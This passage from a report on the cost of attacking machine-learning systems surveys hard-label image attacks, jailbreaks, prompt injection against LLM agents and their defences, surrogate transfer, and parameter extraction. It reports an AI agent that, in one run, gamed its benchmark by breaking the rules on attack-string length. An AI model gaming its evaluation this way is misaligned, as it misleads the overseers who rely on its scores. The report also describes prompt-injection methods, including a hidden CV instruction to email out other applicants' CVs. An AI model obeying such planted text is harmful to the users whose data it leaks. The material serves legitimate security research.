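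Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added momentum to this search in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*. Their attack measures the slope a little further along the path it has been following, which makes better use of earlier queries. In a version for attackers with surrogate models, the attacker also tries tilting the search direction along the surrogates' gradients.

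Their results include targeted attacks on Inception-v4, which takes images of the same size as Inception-v3. They measure the total change to an image as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For their best label-only attack without a surrogate, the average was 59 after 2,000 queries, 26 after 6,000 and 7 after 20,000. In the 2018 experiments, changing every colour value in an image by the full 0.05 would have produced a total change of 26. On this rough comparison, a label-only attacker needed about 450 times fewer queries in 2025 than in 2018. At 1,000 queries a day, the attack would take six days instead of 7.4 years.

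The comparison probably favours the newer attack. Its result is an average rather than a success rate, so many images may have needed more than 6,000 queries. An attack that limits only the total change can also alter a few pixels by much more than 0.05. But even if the real improvement was only 50-fold, the 2.7 million figure is now mainly of historical interest.

Another way to save queries is to search fewer dimensions. Suya, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers*, attacked spam filters that used only 55 features of each email and returned a confidence score. They used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the score varies and uses it to choose the most promising next query. Against one filter, a neural network, the attack needed 16 queries on average, compared with over 400 for random search. They counted every failure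 as 500 queries, so no more than about 3% of the attacks can have failed. However, they changed the numerical features directly and did not have to write emails with those features.

Bayesian optimisation works badly with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. In *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget Regimes*, Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021) made it practical for photographs by searching for a small pattern and enlarging it to cover the whole image. One of their patterns had 18 × 18 coloured squares, or 972 numbers, for a photograph with 150,528. This works because coarse noise tends to fool image classifiers better than fine random noise does.

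### What succeeds with 100 to 1,000 queries

Few attackers can send thousands of queries to a system that charges for them or watches for misuse. Shukla and colleagues limited untargeted, label-only attacks to 1,000 queries and allowed each colour value to change by at most 0.05, the same limit as in 2018. Their attack succeeded on 44% of photographs against Inception-v3, 67% against ResNet50 and 78% against a version of VGG16. Two older label-only attacks, including Sign-OPT, succeeded on between 3% and 16%.

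The successful attacks used 34 to 72 queries on average, so most successes came early. An attacker who had failed after a few hundred queries had little to gain from using the rest of the budget.

It is also unclear how much the answers helped. Every answer is the same until the attack succeeds, so the attacker can only avoid patterns similar to those that have already failed. In a test on ResNet50 with a looser limit, coarse wave-like patterns succeeded 67% of the time and random ones 33%. Much of the success seems to come from knowing in advance what sort of noise fools image classifiers.

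Park and colleagues gave the attacker another kind of advance knowledge, a surrogate model. Their attack starts with changes that fool the surrogate, then corrects them using the target's labels. They compared it with HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the target's labels. In the table, an attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label with a total change of at most 10% of the image's size, measured the same way. VGG-16 and EfficientNet-b3 are ImageNet classifiers.

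| Target and attack | 100 queries | 250 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, labels only | 2.2% | 10.2% | 24.0% | 40.8% |
| VGG-16, labels and a surrogate | 65.5% | 69.2% | 73.3% | 80.9% |
| EfficientNet-b3, labels only | 1.7% | 5.2% | 12.0% | 24.6% |
| EfficientNet-b3, labels and a surrogate | 33.8% | 38.2% | 46.8% | 55.2% |

With 100 queries, attackers almost always failed without a surrogate but had a good chance of success with one. The next 900 queries raised the success rate of attackers with a surrogate by only 15 to 21 percentage points, so most of their advantage came from the surrogate rather than the target's answers.

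The surrogate helped much less against defended models. Park and colleagues also attacked two versions of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. With 1,000 queries and a surrogate, they succeeded 79% of the time against the ordinary version and 22.5% of the time against one with adversarial training. HopSkipJump, without a surrogate, reached 60.5% and 22.1%. Adversarial training also lowered the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images from 93% to 67%.

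These figures are from 2021 and 2024, and the classifiers are older. The newest comparable success rates, which Xu and colleagues published in December 2025, start at a slightly larger budget of 2,000 queries. They are for untargeted, label-only attacks on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. With 2,000 queries, the attack succeeded 16% of the time without a surrogate and 49% with two surrogates. With 10,000 queries, the rates were 31% and 79%. The two studies set different limits on the change to the image, so their rates don't show that CLIP is harder to fool than VGG-16. But both found that surrogates helped a lot against undefended models.

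Liu and colleagues designed their 2026 attack for fewer than 100 queries. Before sending any queries, the attacker measures the mixture of coarse and fine detail in the photograph and generates noise with a similar mixture. Against ResNet-50, this noise changed the label at an average strength of 0.078 per colour value, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 for the starting patterns of earlier attacks. The attacker therefore begins fairly close to the usual limit of 0.05 and can use the queries to reduce the noise to that limit. Liu and colleagues report better success rates than earlier label-only attacks, especially with few queries, and say that the attack also works on commercial image services.

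The gains from coarse noise apply only to images. Someone attacking the company's file filter would need the equivalent for files, such as knowing which kinds of repackaging tend to confuse malware detectors. The winners of the 2020 malware contest had such knowledge. An attacker also cannot turn one working program into another gradually, so following a gradient is not enough. The image results are therefore better evidence about how much each kind of feedback helps than about how many queries a malware author would need.

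### Bits leaked per query

All these counts are for particular attacks, and someone may invent one that needs fewer queries. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) try to calculate the smallest number of queries that any attacker could need in *Bits Leaked per Query*. They apply the idea to language models, though the mathematics is more general.

Let T be something that the attacker wants to find out, such as the wording of a secret prompt, and let Z be everything the attacker can see in one reply. The leakage is the mutual information between the two:

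I(Z;T) = E[log₂(p(z,t) / (p(z)p(t)))]

Here p(z,t) is the probability that the reply is z and the secret is t, and p(z)p(t) is what that probability would be if the reply were unrelated to the secret. E is the average over all cases, and the result is in bits. If the secret is the answer to a yes-or-no question and both answers are equally likely, a reply that is always right leaks 1 bit, one that is right 89% of the time leaks about half a bit, and one that is right half the time leaks nothing.

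Their main theorem says that an attacker who accepts a probability α of being wrong needs at least

N ≥ log₂(1/α) / I_max

queries, where I_max is the most that any single query can leak. If α is 1% and the leakage is 0.1 bits, the attacker needs at least 67 queries. Halving the leakage doubles this number. The theorem assumes that the secret stays the same throughout, and that each reply depends only on the query, the secret and fresh randomness. The attacker may use earlier replies to choose the next query.

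The theorem is false for yes-or-no secrets. If one reply always reveals the answer, the leakage is 1 bit and the attacker needs one query to be certain, but the formula gives a minimum of seven for an error of 1%. The proof relies on Fano's inequality, a standard result that connects errors to missing information. For an error of 1% on an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, the inequality gives a minimum of 0.92 / I_max queries.

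A different formula in the paper does hold if the secret is one of K equally likely possibilities:

N ≥ ((1 − α) log₂K − 1) / I

Suppose a secret prompt is one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely texts and each reply leaks half a bit of information about it. An attacker who accepts an error rate of 1% then needs at least 196 queries, because they must learn about 100 bits, half a bit at a time. Real prompts are not equally likely, so an attacker who can guess the general content has fewer bits to learn.

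The theory fits less well when the attacker wants to make something happen. In a jailbreak, the attacker tries to get a language model to give a harmful answer that its developers trained it not to give. Kaneko and Baldwin define T here as whether the attempt succeeds, but the attacker can see that from the reply. The attacker's problem is to find a prompt that works. Someone trying to get a file past a filter is in the same position.

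Kaneko and Baldwin tested the idea on seven language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama 4 models. They tried to jailbreak the models, extract secret prompts and recover articles that they had trained some of the models to forget. The attacker always saw the answer, and in some tests also saw the model's written reasoning, its logits (the numbers behind the probability of each word) or both. Two attack methods adapted their prompts to the replies, and a third only paraphrased the same request. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries. The researchers estimated the leakage by training another model to detect the connection between what the attacker saw and whether the attack succeeded.

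The number of queries the adaptive attacks needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the leakage. Attackers who saw only the answer needed about 1,000 queries, those with logits needed about 100, and those with the written reasoning needed a few dozen. The paraphrasing attacks needed far more queries and did not follow this pattern, presumably because they did not use the leaked information.

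This relationship may come partly from the definitions. If one prompt in 1,000 succeeds, the attacker needs about 1,000 queries, and a reply can carry at most 0.011 bits about whether the attempt succeeded, because the answer is nearly always no. If one prompt in 100 succeeds, the attacker needs about 100 queries and the maximum rises to 0.081 bits. The number of queries falls tenfold while the possible leakage rises sevenfold, whether or not the attacker learns anything from the replies.

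The comparisons between attackers with different access do not have this problem, because they use actual query counts. The paper is inconsistent about how many queries an attacker saves by seeing both logits and reasoning, describing the saving as roughly tenfold in one place and up to a hundredfold in another. Even a tenfold saving would matter to an attacker limited to a few hundred queries, who might succeed with logits and run out of attempts without them. It would matter much less to an attacker who can send a million queries.

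## Attacks on language-model defences and the access they needed

Most language-model defences target jailbreaks, which come from the user, or prompt injections, which an attacker hides in something the model reads while working for someone else. Suppose the file-filter company gives its recruiters an AI assistant that reads CVs and sends emails. An applicant could hide a line in their CV that instructs the assistant to email them the other applicants' CVs. The applicant never talks to the assistant and may learn the result only if an email arrives.

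### Why gradients help less with text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 30,000 to 150,000. It turns each token into a list of numbers, so an attacker with white-box access can calculate the slope of the loss with respect to those numbers, as with the pixels of a photograph. A colour value can move from 0.40 to 0.39 and still be a colour, but if the numbers for "invoice" move slightly, they no longer belong to any token. The attacker has to switch to a different token, a change so large that the slope is a poor guide to its effect.

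*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced the best-known way around this, called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). The attacker adds a short string of tokens to a request and chooses a loss that falls as the model becomes more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Suppose token u is now at position i of the string. The gradient gives a rough estimate of what would happen if token v replaced it:

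change in loss ≈ g(i,v) − g(i,u)

Here g(i,v) is the slope of the loss with respect to having token v at position i. GCG uses these estimates only to shortlist token swaps. It then runs the model on a random sample of the shortlist and keeps the swap with the lowest loss.

A 20-token string and a vocabulary of 100,000 give about two million possible swaps at each step, so the shortlist saves a lot of work. GCG is still slow. Nasr and colleagues note that it takes 500 steps of 512 trials each, or 256,000 trials, to produce one 20-token string. By the earlier estimate, the white-box image attack needed at most a few hundred backward passes. Every GCG trial requires a copy of the model, so an outsider without one cannot run the attack.

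### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues think gradient attacks on language models are still unreliable, and they used them against only one of the 12 defences they tested. Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO). Three train the model on examples of attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign). Four put a separate filter around the model (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor), and two depend on something the attacker supposedly does not know (Data Sentinel and MELON).

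The study uses three access levels: white-box access, score access, and black-box access, in which the attacker sees only the final output. For a filter, black-box access is decision-only access, but a chatbot's written reply gives the attacker far more information than a filter's label.

The four families of attack are gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search and human effort. All four repeatedly propose inputs, score the results and build on the best ones. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes the inputs and the researchers train it on the scores those inputs receive. In the search attack, one language model rewrites earlier attempts while another grades the target's replies from 1 to 10. The grade replaces the missing confidence score. Ilyas and colleagues needed 50 noisy copies of an image to turn labels into a rough score, whereas a model can often distinguish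 a near miss from an outright refusal by reading one reply.

| Attack | Defences attacked | What the attacker had | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (GCG) | RPO | White-box access | 256,000 trials in the usual set-up, on a private copy | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning | RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Data Sentinel | Token probabilities and the methods section of the paper on the defence | 32 sessions of 5 attempts for each test case | 98% on RPO, 100% on Circuit Breakers and StruQ, every case on Data Sentinel |
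| Search | The other eight | The agent's replies and actions, plus the filters' confidence scores | At most 800, with medians of 13 to 110 for successful attacks | 47% to 100%, depending on the defence and the model |
| Human contest | At least five of the same eight | A live view of the agent's reasoning and actions, but no word of any defence | Repeated submissions, one at a time | At least one success on every challenge |

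RPO is the only defence that was tested against both a gradient attack and a text-based one, and the gradient attack did slightly worse. The comparison covers only one defence and one version of GCG, but it suggests that attackers lose little effectiveness without access to the model's parameters.

Some of the other access would be hard for an outsider to get. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and blocks the text if the model fails. The reinforcement-learning attack scored its attempts partly by how likely Data Sentinel's model was to output the key. An attacker can't calculate that likelihood without the key, which even Kerckhoffs's principle allows the defender to keep secret.

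The search attack ran on 80 test cases from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for AI agents. It produced these results on two of the four models:

| Defence | Success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries | Success, GPT-5 Mini | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
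| PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

The medians leave out failed attacks, so they understate the effort an attacker needs. Still, most successes came early, and the success rate usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of defence. PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

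The headline result also depends on which defences the study included. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack would certainly have failed in most of the chosen cases. They note that such defences suit only some tasks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar split between types of defence when an automated attacker tried to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while a filter in ordinary program code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. The filter's task was easy, since a program can search a reply for a secret it already knows, and no such simple check exists for harmful advice in general.

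A failed automated attack is weak evidence that a defence works. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist prompt injection, tested its own defence and several others with a published black-box attack. In most combinations of model and defence, every attempt scored zero, so the attack could not use the scores to improve its next attempt. The paper does not count this as robustness. A person reading the same replies might have noticed something useful.

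### The human contest

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each of its 40 challenges combined a task, a model and sometimes a defence. Participants had generous feedback, since they saw the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, but they did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

On the 29 challenges that the search attack was also run on, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search attack succeeded on 69%. This compares a crowd with a single run of a program. If 20 people each have an independent 15% chance of success, there is a 96% chance that at least one succeeds. A comparison with individuals is fairer, but only three participants attempted all 29 challenges. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

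Success per submission was far lower. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions to one challenge succeeded without a defence and 0.4% succeeded against MELON. MELON therefore failed only in the sense that someone beat it. A few challenges are listed at 0.0%, even though participants reportedly beat them all. Perhaps the successes were so rare that they rounded to zero, or they met only the looser standard of the main results, which ignores whether the agent also finished the user's task.

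These rates are also a poor measure of a skilled attacker's chances, because they include beginners and careless submissions. On one challenge, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when the organisers added PromptGuard. The filter is very unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably comes from who submitted and how practised they were. But for an attacker who gets one try, the chance of success per attempt matters much more than whether anyone ever succeeds.

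### What knowing the design is worth

MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's task replaced by a harmless request to summarise whatever the agent's tools returned. Summarising does not require sending an email, so if the agent tries to send the same email in both runs, the instruction probably came from the untrusted tool output. The method works best if the attacker does not know about the second run.

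Nasr and colleagues tested the search attack against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B. Without any information about MELON, the attack succeeded in 76% of cases because it happened to find inputs that worked only in the first run. When the researchers gave it full information about the paper and the implementation, it quickly found inputs that behaved differently in the two runs, and success rose to 95%.

The defence, the model and the type of attack stayed the same, so this comparison directly measures how much design knowledge helps an attacker. It raised the success rate by 19 percentage points. With 80 cases, the gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 30 points, but chance probably does not explain all of it. The change looks larger from the defender's side, because the attacker's success rate rose by a quarter while the share of attacks that MELON stopped fell by about four-fifths, from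 24% to 5%.

One comparison is not enough to show how much design knowledge helps in general. MELON depends unusually heavily on secrecy, so the gap would probably be smaller for most other defences. But the uninformed attacker had up to 800 attempts to find the answer by chance, and knowing the design could have mattered more with only five. Both attackers also saw the agent's responses, so the experiment does not show how much knowing the design would help an attacker who gets no feedback, like the applicant with the CV.

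*PIPETTE* (2026), which presents a method for training agents against prompt injection, calls an attacker who knows the defence "defense-adaptive" and one who improves by querying it repeatedly "iterative-adaptive". *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested both kinds against a defence for groups of medical AI agents. Three attacks designed with knowledge of the defence reached their target in 3–14% of cases, while an attacker who knew nothing about the defence but rewrote the text after each answer succeeded in 27–35%.

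In that experiment, feedback seems to have helped the attacker more than design knowledge did. However, the attacks differed, and the one with feedback was stronger even when there was no defence (54–84%, compared with 19–52%). A controlled test would run the same attack with both advantages, with each alone, and with neither. The MELON experiment covers only the two cases with feedback.

Prompt-injection researchers now often assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and can try many times, but can't see its parameters. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives its adaptive attacker the defence's prompts and decision rules but not its weights or gradients. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reveals every technical detail except secret credentials and treats the attacks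 as black-box. This attacker knows about as much as the engineer who left the file-filter company, but usually has many attempts, while she had only one.

### Success at what cost?

Nasr and colleagues consider it normal in security research to give the attacker a lot of computing power, since the question is whether a defence works at all. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take an infeasible amount of computation, but they do not think this applies if a cluster of graphics cards can break it in 24 hours.

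In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) reply that real attackers have budgets and that a defender can win by making attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. They measure the computation an attack uses in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL operations, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 3.5 trillion to process 250 tokens. They calculate how much computation each attack uses to succeed on half of a set of 200 harmful requests.

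The table compares GCG with two attacks that need only black-box access. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite the request after each reply, and JailBroken picks at random from eight ready-made disguises. The figures are the average number of operations, in trillions, for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Model size (parameters) | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 16 | 8 |
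| 3 billion | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| 7 billion | 400 | 39 | 23 |

GCG needed the most access, cost the most and succeeded least often. Against the largest model, it reached a 73% success rate after ten steps, compared with 97% for PAIR and 94% for JailBroken. But GCG normally runs for 500 steps, so stopping after ten probably makes it look much weaker than it is.

The attacks also take little computing time in absolute terms. The GCG experiments took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card for 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request. A 20-fold increase would deter few people. These were small models, though, and an outsider attacking a commercial service faces other obstacles, such as paying for queries or losing an account.

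The results for safety training are more worrying. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter model with a version that had additional safety training. PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. They suggest this happened because the training used ordinary language, whereas GCG produces strings unlike anything a person would write. A company that tested only with GCG would have rejected a version that was safer against PAIR, the attack most outsiders could use. The study did not test attacks adapted to a particular defence, so it does not show how much effort it would have taken to break the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

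Query counts better reflect what an outsider would spend on an attack. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) tested ten models against TEMPEST, an automated attack that holds several conversations at once, drops the unpromising ones and changes tactics when the model resists. The attacker saw only the models' replies. Young tried 100 harmful requests on each model, which took between 893 and 24,456 queries per model, including calls to the attacking and grading models. The table gives only queries to the target, divided by the number of successes.

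| Target | Success rate | Target queries for 100 requests | Target queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 115 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 1,269 | 13 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 2,804 | 67 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 4,260 | 77 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78% | 8,038 | 103 |

The models rank differently by attack success rate than by queries per success. Attacks on Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, had the lowest success rate but took fewer queries per success than attacks on GPT-OSS 20B, perhaps partly because TEMPEST stopped sooner on Kimi K2 Thinking. Whether a defender should prefer a low success rate or a high number of queries per success depends on how many queries an attacker can make before someone stops them.

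The study cost about $2,400, or just under $3 per successful jailbreak. The success rates may be somewhat too high, because DeepSeek V3.1 both wrote the attacks and judged the results. A separate safety classifier gave the same verdict on 79% of a sample of conversations, and in most of the others only DeepSeek labelled the reply harmful.

Newer models resist attacks better, and an attacker limited to a few dozen queries now seems to do much worse than one with a large budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the strongest attacker succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model, in 13% of cases with 150 queries and 34% with the largest budget. That attacker could not see the defender's reasoning. With only 25 queries, a different attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 cases against Gemini Flash 3.6 with Google's additional protections switched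 on. The query budget mattered less against the undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in the 2025 study, where half of the successful attacks needed 13 queries or fewer. The attackers and test cases differ, so these figures do not measure progress exactly.

### An AI agent that improves gradient attacks

Gradient attacks may also be weaker than they could be because nobody has tuned them properly. *Claudini* (2026) gave the AI agent Claude Code a library of 33 published attack methods and a program that measured how well each one worked. For about 100 rounds, the agent wrote a new algorithm to search for attack text, tested it, studied the results and tried again. It did not write the attack text itself.

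One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, which means anyone can download its parameters. It classifies messages as allowed or not allowed under a given safety policy. The researchers tested the methods on 40 requests that the agent had not seen, all about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing method got 47.5% of them past the model, while the agent's best methods from two separate runs got 75% and 80% past it. An appendix gives 40% instead of 75% for the method from the first run, but this inconsistency does not affect the 80% result.

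With 40 requests, 80% means 32 successes instead of 19. The agent reached 80% mostly by combining published ideas and adjusting their settings, and it did much worse when it started with only GCG. In one run it also began to cheat, for example by making the attack string longer than the rules allowed. This improved its score during development but not on the unseen requests.

The agent's methods succeeded in all 50 test cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best earlier method reached 82% after automatic tuning. The agent had developed its algorithms on unrelated models, and they still worked on this one. The researchers ran each algorithm again with full access to the new model, so the attack strings did not need to transfer.

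All of these attacks needed white-box access. Each attack on GPT-OSS-Safeguard also had a budget of 300,000 trillion operations, 750 times what GCG used to reach the halfway point on the largest Qwen2.5 model. *Claudini* cites the need for gradients as a reason to expect little serious misuse. This is reassuring if a company's filter is private, but a company that builds its filter on a downloadable model has already given outsiders most of this white-box access, although they might still have to guess the company's safety policy.

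## Substitute models, extraction and copies of a product

An outsider could try to steal the file filter's parameters, but there may be easier ways to get something similar. They could train their own model to imitate the filter, or work out some of its parameters from its answers. If the company sells the filter as software, they could buy a copy and take it apart or test malware against it in private. Most of these methods let the attacker experiment unobserved and send the company only the finished file.

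### Training a surrogate

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) gave the best-known early demonstration in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They attacked a handwritten-digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, using decision-only access. They sent it 6,400 images, trained a surrogate on the labels it returned, and used the surrogate's gradients to alter more images. MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84% of the altered images.

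The attacker only has to make these queries once and can then attack as many images as they like, and none of the training queries has to be malicious. Someone building a copy of the file filter could submit ordinary files and record the verdicts. The anonymous outsider gets too few attempts for this, but the paying customer could do it.

Attacks transfer because models trained for the same task on similar data tend to rely on the same features, including unreliable ones. If most training photographs of skiers contain snow, two classifiers may both rely on the snow, even though they share no parameters. An attack that hides the snow might then fool both. Transfer fails when an attack exploits something peculiar to the surrogate.

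Liu, Chen and colleagues (2017) found in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that untargeted attacks on photographs transferred easily between models. Targeted attacks almost never did, because the second model usually gave a wrong label other than the one the attacker wanted. Targeted attacks transferred better when they were built against several surrogates at once, probably because a change that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. Some of these attacks also worked on Clarifai, a commercial image service.

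### Transfer between language models

Language models can all read the same text, but each converts it into its own internal numbers. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tested whether this difference affects how attacks transfer between models. It used "soft prompts", which are blocks of internal numbers that go into a model in place of words, and compared models that accept blocks of the same size, so that a soft prompt made for one would fit the others. The soft prompts seemed to work only on the model they were made for, whereas jailbreaks written as text are known to transfer.

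Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, measured how well text attacks transfer between newer models. They used GCG on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to write prompt injections for simulated office agents. Some injections were for a single known task, and others had to work across many tasks. The researchers then took the injections that had sometimes worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on seven other models.

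| Target | Single-task injections | Many-task injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The many-task injections kept between half and three-quarters of their success when transferred within the Qwen family. The single-task ones kept little more than a third, perhaps because they fitted one model and one situation too closely. Nearly all the injections failed on models outside the family.

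A shared family seems to help a lot, but the models outside the Qwen family were also harder to attack. Hofer and colleagues tried TAP, a black-box attack that rewrites an injection based on the target's replies. Even with direct queries to GPT-5, it succeeded only about 5% of the time. Much of the drop between Qwen and GPT-5 is therefore probably due to GPT-5's robustness rather than its different family.

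Results from a public contest also suggest that how well attacks transfer depends on the robustness of the models involved. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) tested attacks that had beaten one model on the others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on every other model, including models from other companies. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but succeeded 25–64% of the time on less robust models.

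It makes sense that an attack that beats a robust model also works on more of the others, since robust models are harder to beat. This is hard for attackers to exploit, because the most robust models in the contest were commercial ones whose parameters they cannot download. To use one as a substitute, they would have to develop the attack on one company's service, where that company could notice them, before trying it on another's.

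Even within a single model, attack strings transfer unevenly between requests. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) tested strings developed for one harmful request by adding them to others. Some strings worked on many requests and some on few. An attacker with a surrogate may still need several live attempts to find a string that works.

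### Do similar models share weaknesses?

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, tried to predict transfer from the models' internals. They gave the same prompts to two models and recorded, for each model, how similar its internal numbers were for every pair of prompts. If K₁ and K₂ are the two resulting tables, the similarity of the models is

CKA = HSIC(K₁,K₂) / √(HSIC(K₁,K₁) · HSIC(K₂,K₂))

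HSIC measures how closely two tables rise and fall together, so CKA works much like a correlation and runs from 0 to 1. It is high if both models represent a question about poisons as close to one about explosives and far from one about cakes. The two models do not need to have the same internal values, or even the same number of them.

The rank correlation between CKA and the transfer of GCG attacks was +0.91 among pairs of models from the same family and −0.34 among pairs from different families, where more similar pairs had slightly less transfer. Wertheizer and colleagues argue that shared internal structure explains transfer. The within-family result supports this, but the cross-family result counts against it, and cross-family transfer matters most to an attacker whose target has no open-weight relatives. The models were also small and mostly dated from 2024 or earlier.

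They then trained models to process harmful prompts differently from another model. On Mistral-7B, the success rate of transferred attacks fell from 36% to 1.1%. This is a promising defence against surrogates, but it is weaker evidence about why attacks transfer, because the training also pushed the model towards refusing harmful requests. An attacker with white-box access could still get past the defence. One attack on the models' internal numbers succeeded 40–88% of the time against the two largest defended models.

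Short of an exact copy, the closest possible surrogate for a company's model is the public model the company started from. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) compared a public model called Laya with a version of it after further training. The same attacks succeeded on average 56% of the time against the public model and 31% against the further-trained version. Across 45 combinations of attack and setting, the rank correlation between the two sets of success rates was 0.95. Results on the public model are therefore a very good guide to which attacks to try first, although they overestimate how often those attacks will work.

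But further training can also remove the weaknesses. Against a version trained on examples of some of the attacks, the average attack success rate was only 2.7%, and kinds of attack not included in the training succeeded almost as rarely. A company that customises a public model without training it against attacks probably inherits much of the public model's vulnerability.

### Transfer through images

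Attacks hidden in images seem to transfer better than GCG strings. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, altered photographs slightly so that commercial models would describe a different scene. They found the parts of each photograph that mattered most by covering parts of it and checking how an open-weight model's description changed. They then used the gradients of several other open models to decide how to alter the photograph.

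The altered images succeeded up to 93% of the time against GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though the attacker had never queried the target. When the attacker used the target's descriptions to find the important parts, the best rate rose to 97%. These are the highest rates reported, so typical results may be lower, but they suggest querying the target added little.

The large gap between these results and those of Hofer and colleagues has at least two possible explanations. First, an attacker can adjust an image by tiny amounts to suit several surrogates at once, which is much harder with words. Second, making a model misdescribe a photograph is probably easier than making an agent send an email against its user's wishes, and developers have put less work into preventing it. A high transfer rate for images is therefore not evidence that hidden instructions would transfer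 equally well.

### Extracting parameters through queries

A surrogate copies what the target does, usually with different parameters. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) used only the answers from OpenAI's and Cohere's paid services to train surrogates for the companies' embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that search engines can compare. The paper suggests an attacker could use such a surrogate to write passages that a search engine running the original model would rank too highly.

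Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered actual parameters. A language model's last layer turns h internal numbers into a score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

z = W · g(p)

Here g(p) is the list of internal numbers for the prompt p, W is the last layer's table of parameters, and z is the list of scores. The model's width, h, is usually a few thousand, while l is tens of thousands or more.

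Suppose a tiny model has five tokens but only two internal numbers. Each answer contains five scores, one per token, but after two unrelated prompts, every later list of scores is a weighted sum of the first two. The attacker can therefore tell that the model's width, meaning its count of internal numbers, is two. On a public model with a width of 2,048, the same calculation gave 2,047. With enough answers, the attacker can also recover W, the matrix that turns the internal numbers into scores, except for an unknown mixing of those numbers.

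Commercial services did not return every score. OpenAI's service returned only the five most likely tokens with their log-probabilities, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. By combining the two, an attacker could reconstruct the remaining scores. The researchers got OpenAI's permission before testing five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
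|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

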